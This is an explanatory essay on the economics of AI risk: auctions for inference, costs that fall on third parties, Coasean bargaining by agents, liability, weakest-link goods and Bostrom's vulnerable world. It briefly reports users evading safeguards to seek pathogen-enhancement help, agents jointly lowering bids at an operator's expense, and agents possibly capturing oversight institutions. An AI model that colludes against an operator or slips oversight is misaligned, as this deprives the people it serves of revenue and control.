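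An auction can set the price from users' bids. *Inference Auctions* (2026) describes one for access to AI models at busy times, in which each winner pays the value the other bidders lose because it took a place. If two jobs worth $9 and $5 compete for the last place, the $9 job gets it and its user pays $5. Users do best to bid what a job is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay if they do. In experiments, this auction raised the total benefit to users. An auction would also have filled both servers in the study of unused capacity, because the auctioneer would have collected all nine requests before assigning the eight places. An auction assigns places centrally, but users still decide what their jobs are for and how much they are worth.

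Agents have to know those values, however. *MarketBench* (2026) points out that such mechanisms work when agents can estimate their own costs and limits accurately. In *BLAST* (2026), AI agents traded radio spectrum. In auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, they reached 64.9% efficiency, compared with 55.4% for simple programs with fixed rules, but still missed over a third of the possible gain.

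Learning what a person wants is harder still. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two experiments in which agents traded for real people. In Project Swap, agents exchanged books for 201 participants, whose results scored 0.55 by their own rankings when 0.89 was attainable. Imprecise information about their preferences accounted for 85% of the shortfall. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents listed people's belongings and negotiated the sales, and the people then met to hand over the goods. The same bike sold for $38 when the seller's agent was Claude Haiku, the smaller model, and for $65 when it was Claude Opus. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so a seller with the weaker agent might never know that a stronger one could have got a higher price.

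Agents can also learn to keep a price down. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents bid for shares of a fixed capacity, with each agent's share proportional to its bid. In theory, strategic bidding under this rule loses at most a quarter of the possible benefit. Suppose that two agents each value the whole capacity at 2. If each considers only its own profit in the current round, both bid 0.5, get half the capacity and make a profit of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but makes a profit of 0.9. When the instructions explained this, the agents lowered their bids together. Yao and colleagues describe this as cooperation that brings the market close to its best outcome, but they count only the bidders' profits. In the example, lower bids don't improve how the capacity is used, and they reduce the operator's revenue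 from 1 to 0.2. An operator who relied on the price to decide whether to build more capacity would underestimate demand.

Users can also set a price among themselves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on classic dilemmas such as this one: each of two players can give up 1 point so that the other gains 2. If both give, they end up with 2 points each, and if neither does, they end up with 1 each. If only one gives, that player ends up with nothing and the other with 3. The models consistently refused to give in single games. Repeated games with the same partner made them more cooperative, but repeated games helped much less when partners changed, as they would among millions of users. The most effective remedies were a mediator that could act for both players and a contract with payments between them.

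The payments penalize refusing. Suppose both players agree that anyone who refuses while the other gives must pay the other 1.5 points. Refusing when the other gives then earns 1.5 points instead of 3, less than the 2 from giving. Giving when the other refuses earns 1.5 instead of nothing, more than the 1 from refusing too. Each player is now better off giving, whatever the other does, and neither has to care about the other. But both have to sign the contract first, and it doesn't benefit anyone outside it.

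## Costs that fall on third parties

A contract between two AI agents protects only the people who sign it. The second premise of the case for AI is that when a use harms anyone else, something makes the user or provider who caused the harm bear its cost. If nothing does, a user can choose sensibly for herself and still do net harm. Suppose a use of AI is worth $50 to her and costs other people $80. Each such use leaves people as a whole $30 worse off, counting her gain.

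AI makes many uses that harm third parties easy. A fraudster can have an agent write 10,000 personal messages and take $1,000 from one victim. He gains only what the victim loses, while the other 9,999 recipients have to work out whether their messages are genuine, and banks add checks that slow down honest customers. Users can also harm others unknowingly by running insecure software. A shop owner whose agent builds her a booking site can see that it takes bookings, but not that it exposes her customers' card numbers.

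One person's use of AI can also reduce another person's privacy. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on how AI agents may change markets, describes a hypothetical model trained on Bob's social media posts that reveals something about him when Amy asks. Amy gets her answer and the provider gets its fee, but Bob has no say. The chapter also warns that a company could guess from someone's vitamin purchases that she is pregnant, and that an employer could then offer her a lower salary.

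Agents can also overload a channel that other people need. Suppose 1,000 people are competing for 100 vacancies. If each person applies for five, employers get an average of 50 applications per vacancy. If everyone's agent applies for everything, each vacancy gets 1,000. At $1 to read each application, the cost of filling a vacancy rises from $50 to $1,000, but there are still only 100 jobs. An applicant who applies for fewer jobs just loses her chance to the others. According to a September 2025 draft of the same chapter, many firms already report several times more applications than in previous years. Employers also learn less from each application, because a carefully tailored letter no longer shows that the applicant particularly wants the job.

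### Taxes, bargains and lawsuits

The English economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing a harmful activity by the amount of harm it does to others. If each application costs an employer $1 to read, a $1 fee would lead people to apply only where the chance of a job is worth more than $1 to them. Like the toll on drivers going into town, the fee depends only on the harm one more application does, not on what the job means to the applicant. Such a tax also has to distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones, which a tax on computing power can't do.

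Charging for harm where it occurs often works better. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, lets site owners charge AI agents for collecting their pages. Shahidi and colleagues see Pigou's logic in this, but the fee only loosely resembles a Pigouvian tax, which is meant to match the harm done to others. The owner sets the fee and keeps the money, so a site with unique content can charge far more than the traffic costs it.

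Sometimes nobody knows the size of the harm in advance. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose payments that depend on how things turn out. Each participant pays or receives an amount based on the gap between its activity and the market average, at a price tied to a public measure of the overall result. For example, a company that sends 1,000 more automated messages than average would pay little in a year with few complaints and a lot in a year with many. A company that sends 1,000 fewer than average would receive what the first company pays that year. The regulator would not have to predict the harm, but would still have to count each company's messages.

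In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that when a factory's smoke harms others, the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm, whichever side suffers it. He called this "a problem of a reciprocal nature" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes*, 2023), because stopping the smoke would harm the factory's owner. He disagreed with most economists, who had concluded from Pigou that the owner should have to pay for the damage.

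Suppose an AI company collects pages from a small archive's website so fast that the archive has to spend an extra $300 a month on servers. Slowing down would cost the company $200 a month. If the archive has the right to refuse, the company will slow down, because that is cheaper than paying the archive $300 to accept the traffic. If the company has the right to collect pages freely, the archive can offer it $250 to slow down, and both gain. The company slows down either way, and the legal right determines only who pays. If slowing down cost $400, the company would continue at full speed under either rule.

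This works only when bargaining is easy. The costs of finding the other party, striking a deal and enforcing it are called transaction costs, and they often exceed the gain. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* points out that Coase treated a world without transaction costs as imaginary, and that economists paid more attention to the early sections of his article than to the later ones, about a world full of such costs. Coase wanted economists to compare imperfect arrangements with one another, much as Demsetz did later.

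Liability makes whoever causes harm compensate the victim afterwards. A court can examine what happened, and someone who expects to pay for the damage has a reason to prevent it. But the victim has to discover the harm, find out who caused it and prove it, and whoever caused it must have enough money to pay the compensation.

### Agents that bargain for everyone

AI agents may make Coase's bargains practical by cutting transaction costs. Shahidi and colleagues observe that agents may be able to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, takes this idea furthest in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines that everybody has an agent with detailed information about their preferences that negotiates for them all day, so that work costing $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies.

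In his main example, a delivery truck is about to take a street where a child with asthma lives. The residents' agents announce a price for driving through, and the truck's agent either pays it or chooses another route. Suppose 40 households would each accept 5 cents to put up with the fumes, $2 in total, and a detour costs the truck $1.50. The truck takes the detour. If the detour cost $3, the truck would drive through and the residents would share at least $2. A general ban on trucks would force the detour even when it costs more than the residents would accept, and with no rule the truck would drive through even when the detour costs less. Without agents, negotiating with 40 households would cost far more than the dollar or less that the better route saves.

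Agents could also help people who can rarely organize. Krier suggests that 10,000 residents near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting more pollution. This is the most attractive part of his proposal, because ordinary bargaining works worst when harm is spread thinly over many people.

### Rights, hold-outs and absent victims

Even when bargaining is easy, who has to pay whom depends on who starts with the legal right, and this can change the outcome. Suppose a family wouldn't give up clean air for less than $500 but could afford only $100 to buy it, and polluting is worth $300 to a factory. The air stays clean if the family starts with the right to clean air, but the factory pollutes if it starts with the right to pollute. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient, so bargaining won't lead from one to the other. Krier accepts this and calls the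 choice of starting rights a constitutional one. He would begin with the rights courts have already established and leave changes to democratic politics, which he hopes agents will improve.

Courts may not have established the right yet for new uses of AI. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) describes this situation in copyright. By April 2026 there were about 280 licensing deals between copyright holders and AI companies, but a count cited in the paper also lists 97 American copyright suits against AI companies. OpenAI's deal with the publisher News Corp was reportedly worth over $250 million, while individual writers have mostly had no deal to negotiate. President Trump said in 2025 that paying for every article an AI system learns from is "not doable". Jurcys and Fenwick propose AI agents that would negotiate for each creator, which addresses the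 practical part of his objection. Someone would still have to decide whether AI companies need the creators' permission.

If many people must agree, each of them can hold out for more. Krier's remedy is a bargaining club, in which each member privately enters a minimum price and software combines these into one offer. Suppose that a developer wants to put up an ugly building, which would earn her $150,000, and that ten neighbors would each accept $10,000. Krier argues that exaggerating doesn't benefit a neighbor, because it risks blocking the deal and everyone receives the same price. But if every neighbor has to agree, that price can't be lower than the highest minimum. If one neighbor enters $14,000, the total rises to $140,000, the developer still accepts, and he gains $4,000. If he misjudges how much she will pay, he blocks a building that would have left everyone better off.

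Better software can't remove this problem entirely. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation and can't be sure a deal is worthwhile. They proved that under quite general conditions, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy will produce every worthwhile deal. Their result holds even if bargaining is free.

To discourage people who habitually demand absurd prices, Krier would also tax them on the value they claim. This is reasonable when somebody claims his house is worth $10 million in order to block a development. It would be cruel if applied to clean air, because the parents of a sicker child would truthfully claim more and so owe more tax. Measuring harm can also create new harm. In another of Krier's examples, a health insurer's agent studies what customers eat and offers them a discount for buying less sugar.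 He thinks cryptography can protect their privacy, but the insurer still has to learn enough to set the discount.

Some victims can't take part in a negotiation, even through an agent. Krier suggests that governments provide basic agents for people who can't afford one, but an agent can't negotiate for the shop's customers over a security flaw that nobody has discovered, and it can't ask people born in 2060 what they would accept. Both groups need somebody else to make a rule on their behalf.

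Lower transaction costs also make some harms worse. The agents that can negotiate with 40 households in a second can also apply for 100 jobs in that time. If nobody has a right to be free of automated messages, an agent can threaten to send a million of them unless it is paid a fee. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by making some actions costly again, for instance by charging for each post. They regard the overall effect of agents on welfare as an open empirical question. Krier himself doesn't think bargaining can handle catastrophic harms, which he leaves to the state.

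### Users too poor to pay

Liability needs no agreement in advance, so it can protect people who never had a chance to bargain. Its main weakness is that whoever causes the harm may be unable to pay for all of it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed what happens when the harm exceeds that party's assets and insurance, and stressed that this can happen to firms as well as individuals.

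Suppose that a use of AI is worth $1,000 to a user but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 million in harm. The expected harm is $10,000, ten times what the use is worth to her. But if she owns $500,000, a court can take no more than that, so her expected payment is only $50 and she goes ahead. Only someone who could pay more than $10 million would have a financial reason to stop.

Her lack of money also gives her less reason to be careful. Suppose she could pay an expert $200 to check the system first, reducing the risk to 1 in 200,000. The expected harm would fall to $500, and the use would be worthwhile, since the $1,000 would cover both the check and the expected harm with $300 left over. But the check would lower her own expected payment only from $50 to $2.50, so she won't spend $200 on it. She would need about $2.1 million at stake for the check to pay for itself.

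Compulsory insurance would make her pay for the full expected harm through her premium if the policy covered the full $100 million. If the law required only $1 million of cover, a fair premium would be $100. According to Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, insurance improves incentives to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful people are, but weakens those incentives when insurers can't. The table shows this for the same user, leaving out the insurer's own costs.

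| Arrangement | Her expected cost without the check | Her expected cost with the check | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, with $500,000 to lose | $50 | $202.50 | Goes ahead without it |
| Full insurance, insurer can verify the check | $10,000 | $700 | Goes ahead with it |
| Full insurance, insurer can't verify it | $10,000 | $10,200 | Gives up the use |

In the last case, the insurer can't offer careful users the $500 premium, because everyone would claim to be careful and then skip the check. It has to charge $10,000, so a use that could have been worthwhile doesn't happen. The law could instead require users to have a minimum amount of assets, but Shavell notes that this may wrongly exclude people with less money. It could exclude someone with $500,000 who would willingly pay for the check.

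Making the provider liable brings in a much richer defendant. A provider worth billions would have a strong reason to build the check into its product or refuse the use, but it would first have to recognize the use. If one use in a thousand carries this risk and the provider can't tell which, the expected harm averages $10 across all uses. Adding $10 to the price of every use would drive away people who want help with a thank-you letter, but not someone whose dangerous use is worth $1,000 to her. To do better, the provider would have to monitor what its users do, which would reduce their privacy.

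In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe how the relevant knowledge is divided among developers, the firms that adapt their models, and users. The developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how people will use it. The firm that adapts it to a particular task often has less technical skill, and the user knows the task but may not know the weaknesses. Reed and colleagues would keep regulated users primarily responsible, while recognizing that developers and adapting firms share responsibility according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

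The law on harm caused by AI was still developing in 2026. Reed and colleagues explain that people's legal responsibility for their human agents and machines usually depends on whether they could have foreseen the risk and what precautions they took. The errors of autonomous AI may be unforeseeable, in which case the victim goes without compensation. In January 2026 a British taskforce was still consulting on a draft statement of how English law deals with liability for such harm. The European Union has gone further with its 2024 directive on product liability, which explicitly covers software and updates. Shahidi and colleagues called it the most advanced attempt so far to address the problem. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers injury and damage to property, but an invasion of privacy alone isn't enough for a claim, so Bob would have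 to rely on other laws.

Some people escape liability because nobody finds them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish these "disappearing" defendants from those who can't pay, two problems that earlier writers had often treated as one. If victims can identify only one fraudster in five, a court could restore the incentive to avoid harm by making the one they identify pay five times the damage. Higher damages don't deter someone who already can't pay.

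### Markets with rules for agents

Two papers from Google DeepMind propose to build such safeguards into the markets where agents trade, rather than rely on free trade among agents to produce good results by itself. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that current trends lead to an agent economy that nobody designed and that is closely linked to the human one. They worry about something like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. They therefore suggest a "sandbox economy", a set of digital markets whose connections to the rest of the economy people can control. One way to loosen those connections is to give agents a separate currency and oversee how people exchange it for ordinary money. They acknowledge that a completely sealed market would be useless.

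In one design by Tomašev and colleagues, every user gets the same budget, and agents bid for shared resources such as computing power and data. Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and one spends 80 on computing and 20 on data while the other does the opposite. By the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's standard, the result is fair if neither would rather have what the other got. Equal budgets address the problem that a rich family can outbid a poor one for clean air. But the researchers admit that a more capable agent may bid better with the same budget, and that people without agents would need some other way to take part.

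Equal budgets also give people a reason to pose as several users. The paper therefore suggests requiring proof that each account belongs to a unique person, such as an iris scan. Agents would build a reputation from signed digital certificates. For example, a marketplace could certify that a seller had completed a sale, and a later buyer could check the signature and decide whether to trust that marketplace. Automated monitors would watch for fraud, other systems could freeze suspicious transactions, and people would judge the hardest cases.

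In *Distributional AGI Safety*, which Krier co-wrote, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) focus more on groups of agents that become dangerous together. Their proposal includes a version of Pigou's tax. An agent would pay a high fee for adding text that is 95% redundant to a shared database, because this makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. An agent that adds new and verifiable information would pay little. They also consider a tiny tax on every interaction between agents to discourage spam, but warn that this has its own drawbacks.

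Their other rules address both ways of escaping liability. Every agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity, which makes it harder for a defendant to disappear. Before a risky task, an agent would have to deposit money that it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. In the example of the $100 million harm, the user would pay for the check if about $2.1 million were at stake. She has only $500,000, so she would need a backer or an insurer, who would want to know how careful she is.

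Safety checks take time and computing power, so careless agents could undercut careful ones, as in Akerlof's market for used cars. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests certificates that would let safer agents charge more. These measures require institutions to run the register of identities, issue the certificates and judge disputes, and the paper warns that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture those institutions for their own purposes. Many of the measures also remain undeveloped.

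A market's rules bind only those who join it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, finds that an organization can apply fewer of the available controls itself as its agents begin to deal with outsiders. One company can set rules for all its own agents, and several companies can agree on rules for a shared platform, but no central authority governs agents on the open internet. Deposits and certificates can discipline a business that wants access to customers on a shared platform, but they don't restrain a fraudster whose agent sends messages straight to people's phones, because the fraudster doesn't need to join.

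## One user's harm and damage that cannot be undone

A fraudster who ignores a market's rules does limited damage, and everyone else can carry on. The fifth premise of the case for AI is that, likewise, no mistake is too large or too lasting to correct. That premise is false if one user can do harm that nobody can repair. The result then depends on the most dangerous user, however well the others behave.

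### Sums, weakest links and best shots

A public good is something that benefits everyone, including people who didn't contribute to it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of the contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. If person $i$ contributes $x_i$, the amount $X$ that everybody gets may be

$$X = \sum_i x_i \ \text{(sum)}, \qquad X = \min_i x_i \ \text{(weakest link)}, \qquad X = \max_i x_i \ \text{(best shot)}.$$

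Each donation to a lighthouse adds to the total. Farmers who each maintain a stretch of the same sea wall are only as safe as its lowest stretch, so if nine build to 3 meters and the tenth builds to 1 meter, all ten are protected only to 1 meter. If ten laboratories look for a vaccine, everyone can use the best vaccine they find.

Spam follows the sum rule, since one sender more or less hardly matters. A repair for a software flaw is a best-shot good, because others can copy it from whoever finds it first. Keeping AI from helping someone make a virus more contagious is a weakest-link good, because a user refused by nine providers can still get help from a tenth that agrees.

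Many independent providers help with best-shot goods for the same reason that they hurt with weakest-link goods. If each of ten laboratories has a 10% chance of finding a vaccine, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. By the same calculation, if each of ten providers has a 10% chance of having careless safeguards, there is a 65% chance that at least one does.

Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats Hirshleifer's two rules as extremes, with "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods in between. The security of small websites is probably a weaker-link good. A shop's insecure booking site mostly endangers its own customers, and it endangers other businesses only if an attacker can use it to reach them.

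People have more reason to do their share of a weakest-link good, because nobody else can make up for it if they don't. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. But the incentive weakens as the group grows. If 1,000 people are each 99% likely to do their part, the chance that all of them do is about 0.004%, so one person's care makes almost no difference to the outcome. People who want the group to fail don't have this incentive at all.

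### A billion users and one disaster

Suppose that each of a billion users has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. The year passes safely only if all of them avoid it, so the chance of at least one disaster is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{10^9} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%.$$

This figure depends heavily on the chance that any one user causes a disaster, which nobody knows. If that chance is one in ten billion, the overall chance of a disaster falls to about 10%, and if it is one in a hundred million, the overall chance is nearly 100%. Risks this small can't be measured from records of ordinary use.

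The calculation also assumes that users are independent and equally dangerous. The table shows the effect of relaxing each assumption while keeping the average at one disaster per year.

| Who carries the risk | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| A billion users, one in a billion each | 63% |
| 1,000 users, one in a thousand each | 63% |
| Two users, one in two each | 75% |
| A billion users, ten in a billion each, but only in one year out of ten | 10% |

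If independent users' probabilities of causing a disaster add up to one, the chance of a disaster is at least 63%, and concentrating the risk in a few people raises it. Unequal risk also changes which safeguards work. A safeguard has to cover nearly everyone if all users are equally dangerous. But if 1,000 people share all the risk equally and someone can identify 900 of them, stopping those 900 cuts the chance of disaster from 63% to about 10% without restricting anyone else.

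In the last row, users' risks are correlated. For example, a trick for getting around safeguards might spread to everyone in one year out of ten, with no risk in the other nine. Disasters then happen in fewer years, but a bad year brings ten of them on average. This is much better than independent risks if a single disaster is beyond repair. It may be worse if people can recover from one disaster but not from ten, as with the 1,000 clinics that all sent out a wrong dosage on the same day.

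The little evidence available suggests that some users pose far more risk than others. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. We can't tell from these cases how many of the users meant harm, or how many others went unnoticed. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading AI developers and government AI institutes now consider a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack a credible concern.

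### One optimist is enough

People who mean well can also cause a disaster. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a step that any one of several people can take and that affects everybody. All of them want to take it only if it serves the common good. Its true value is $V^*$, but each person sees only an estimate, which is $V^*$ plus an independent random error. If $V^*$ is negative and each person has a probability $p$ of mistakenly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one of $N$ people goes ahead is

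$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Suppose that $V^* = -1$ and that the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A person deciding alone wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50% with four people, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty. The risk grows even though nobody is selfish or biased, because the highest estimate decides, and the highest of many estimates tends to be far too high. If the five people acted on the average of their estimates, they would wrongly go ahead only about 1% of the time.

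Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin did. He had a dozen or two brought from England, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm and would be nice to hunt. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. An AI provider that releases a model's weights also makes a decision for everyone that cannot be undone.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy for the unilateralist's curse. One is for people to share and discuss their evidence, though this takes time, and spreading the information is sometimes itself the dangerous step. Another is for each person to allow for the curse privately. Someone about to act alone should ask why nobody else has acted, and require a higher estimate of the action's value before going ahead. In a version of the model where the true values vary around zero as widely as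 the errors in people's estimates, the best threshold for acting is an estimate of 0.54 with two people and 1 with four.

The third remedy is to let the group decide, even if members keep their own opinions. In the example with five people, a majority vote would approve the harmful step only 3% of the time. If the step were good, with $V^* = 1$, the vote would approve it 97% of the time. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. A conference at Asilomar the following February produced broadly accepted guidelines. This worked because the scientists could find one another and were willing to wait, which is much harder to arrange among users of AI.

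The curse also applies in reverse: when any one party can block a step, a single mistaken party can stop a good one. Buterin's proposed off switch, which would stop industrial AI chips unless three international bodies all signed off every week, has this weakness. If continuing is worth $+1$ and each body judges independently with the same errors as before, there is a 40% chance that at least one wrongly refuses and the chips stop. Requiring only two of the three signatures would lower the chance of a wrongful shutdown to about 7%.

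Critics reply that the world owes a lot to people who acted without permission. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this argument and cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that their principle might have done badly if people had followed it throughout history. One of their own examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that people used to be too deferential for other reasons. The objection is convincing for steps that others can reverse or ignore, because people can keep the good results and drop most of the bad ones. It is much weaker for steps that can't be undone, such as releasing rabbits.

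### Errors that nobody survives

Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. If the risk of ruin is 1% each year, the chance of lasting a century is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. To have a 90% chance, people would have to keep the yearly risk to about 0.1%.

Average results can hide this danger. Suppose one way of using AI makes the world 5% richer every year but carries a 1% yearly risk of ruin, while a more cautious way makes it 3% richer with no such risk. After a century, the risky way leaves the world 48 times as rich on average, and the cautious way 19 times. But the risky way's average combines a 37% chance of being 131 times as rich with a 63% chance of having nothing. An industry with thousands of bakeries can take such risks because new bakeries replace the 1% that fail each year, but there is no other world to replace ours.

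The yearly risk can fall over time. If it starts at 1% and halves every decade, the chance of surviving a century is about 82%. Long-term survival therefore depends heavily on whether people can reduce the risk by learning from errors that are not fatal.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares two calculations by American nuclear scientists. In the 1940s, they calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. In 1954, they expected a test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, but the scientists could correct their theory. Bostrom thinks we may have been lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation,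 because igniting the atmosphere would have left no one to learn from the error.

### The value and cost of waiting

If a step can't be undone, it may be better to wait even when the step looks worthwhile. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop wild land. Waiting keeps both options open, since the land can still be developed next year.

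Suppose that releasing an AI system has an 80% chance of doing good worth 100 and a 20% chance of doing irreversible harm worth 300. Releasing it now is worth $0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 300 = 20$ on average. Suppose also that a year of testing would reveal which case is true, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 90. Waiting is then worth $0.8 \times 90 = 72$ on average, because the developer never releases the system if it is harmful. Waiting is better here because the harm cannot be undone. If the developer could instead withdraw the system after the first signs of trouble and limit the harm to 30, releasing it now would be worth 74, slightly more than waiting.

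Waiting has value only if people learn something in the meantime. If they wait a year and find no new evidence, they lose that year's benefits and face the same choice again.

Delay can also cause permanent losses. A patient may die while regulators are still studying a treatment that could have helped. In the example, waiting is better only if the loss from a year's delay is less than 75. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, criticize resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. If so, delaying the cars leads to more deaths on the road. Bostrom, who worries more than most about dangerous inventions, says that stopping all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe.

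Rivals make waiting harder. Bostrom imagines that the scientists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study could have settled the question. All sides would have been safer if everyone had waited, and the scientists would have wanted that. But they feared that Hitler would go ahead, so they might have decided to take the risk themselves.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

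The first of the three claims in Bostrom's hypothesis is that technological development will continue. He compares it to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black one by default destroys the civilization that draws it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent anything.

The second claim is that the urn contains a black ball. Nuclear weapons might have been one if they had been easy to make. They require several kilograms of material that is hard to produce. Bostrom thinks that if glass, metal and a battery had been enough, hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, for reasons such as hatred, extortion, delusion or curiosity. How easy an invention must be to make to count as a black ball depends on how much damage one use can do. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled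 people needed a year to build a small nuclear bomb, but a pathogen that kills billions would be a black ball even if it took the same effort, because one group would only have to succeed once.

The third claim is that the world can't currently prevent this. States can't reliably stop individuals who prepare in secret, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. If all three claims are true and these conditions don't change, devastation becomes extremely likely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

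Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The second claim is the weakest, since no invention so far has been a black ball. But that record is weaker evidence about AI that could help many people with tasks that used to need an expert.

Besides individuals with the means of mass destruction, he considers technologies that could reward whichever state strikes first, or lead millions of people to do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe. He also considers an experiment that everybody thought safe but that destroys the world by accident. The slight damage from millions of people is a sum in Hirshleifer's terms, so taxes or liability can help with it even if a few people escape them. They are not enough when one person who escapes them can kill billions.

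Reducing the number of dangerous people helps less than one might expect. Suppose the number needed to cause devastation could be anything from one to a million, with each of the six tenfold ranges equally likely. Halving the number of dangerous people then lowers the risk by only about 5%, because a factor of two spans about 0.3 of one tenfold range. Bostrom's estimate is 5% or 10%. This case differs from the example with 1,000 dangerous users, each of whom probably does nothing, because here anyone dangerous who has the means will act.

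He concludes that general protection would require extremely effective policing, global governance, or both. His most extreme illustration is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. He also argues that such a system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond.

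A regulator needs little of the local knowledge Hayek described to ban a pathogen. But to catch everyone who might make one, an authority may need to watch people who have done nothing wrong, which gives it great power. Bostrom himself warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government with a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative, which would also be a harm that can't be undone. Suppose surveillance cut the yearly risk of devastation from 1% to 0.1% but added a 1% yearly risk of permanent tyranny. The chance of avoiding both for a century would be 33%, compared with a 37% chance of avoiding devastation without surveillance.

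Bostrom doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. More limited measures raise fewer of these problems. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a DNA synthesis machine.

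### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more optimistic about coping without extraordinary control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal even though both transformed society. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species.

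Their argument separates a technology's development into three stages. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, creating a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion is slow because people and organizations have to change how they work. If the effects of AI arrive slowly, people have time to notice problems and correct them, so the risk of ruin can fall as they learn.

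For the dangers that remain, Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, meaning many separate defenses that prevent or limit harm. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that continues their argument, calls attempts to keep AI out of the wrong hands brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. It warns that governments neglecting resilience may later have to take more onerous and less effective measures. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, also calls for layered defenses against biological weapons made with AI.

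Several partial defenses can provide strong protection together, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose an attacker has to get past a model's refusals, a DNA company's checks, a laboratory's security, an outbreak monitoring system and a stock of vaccines. If each independently stops 80% of attempts, only $0.2^5$, or 1 in 3,125, gets past them all. But if 1 in 20 attackers has a method that defeats all five, at least that share will succeed.

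*AI is not normal technology*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects don't show that AI is like past technologies. Relying on slow diffusion is also a problem because it describes how long a typical law firm or hospital takes to adopt AI, while the danger depends on the fastest and most reckless user, who doesn't need a committee's approval. Slow adoption may even increase the danger if hospitals are also slow to install defenses.

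### What separates the two views

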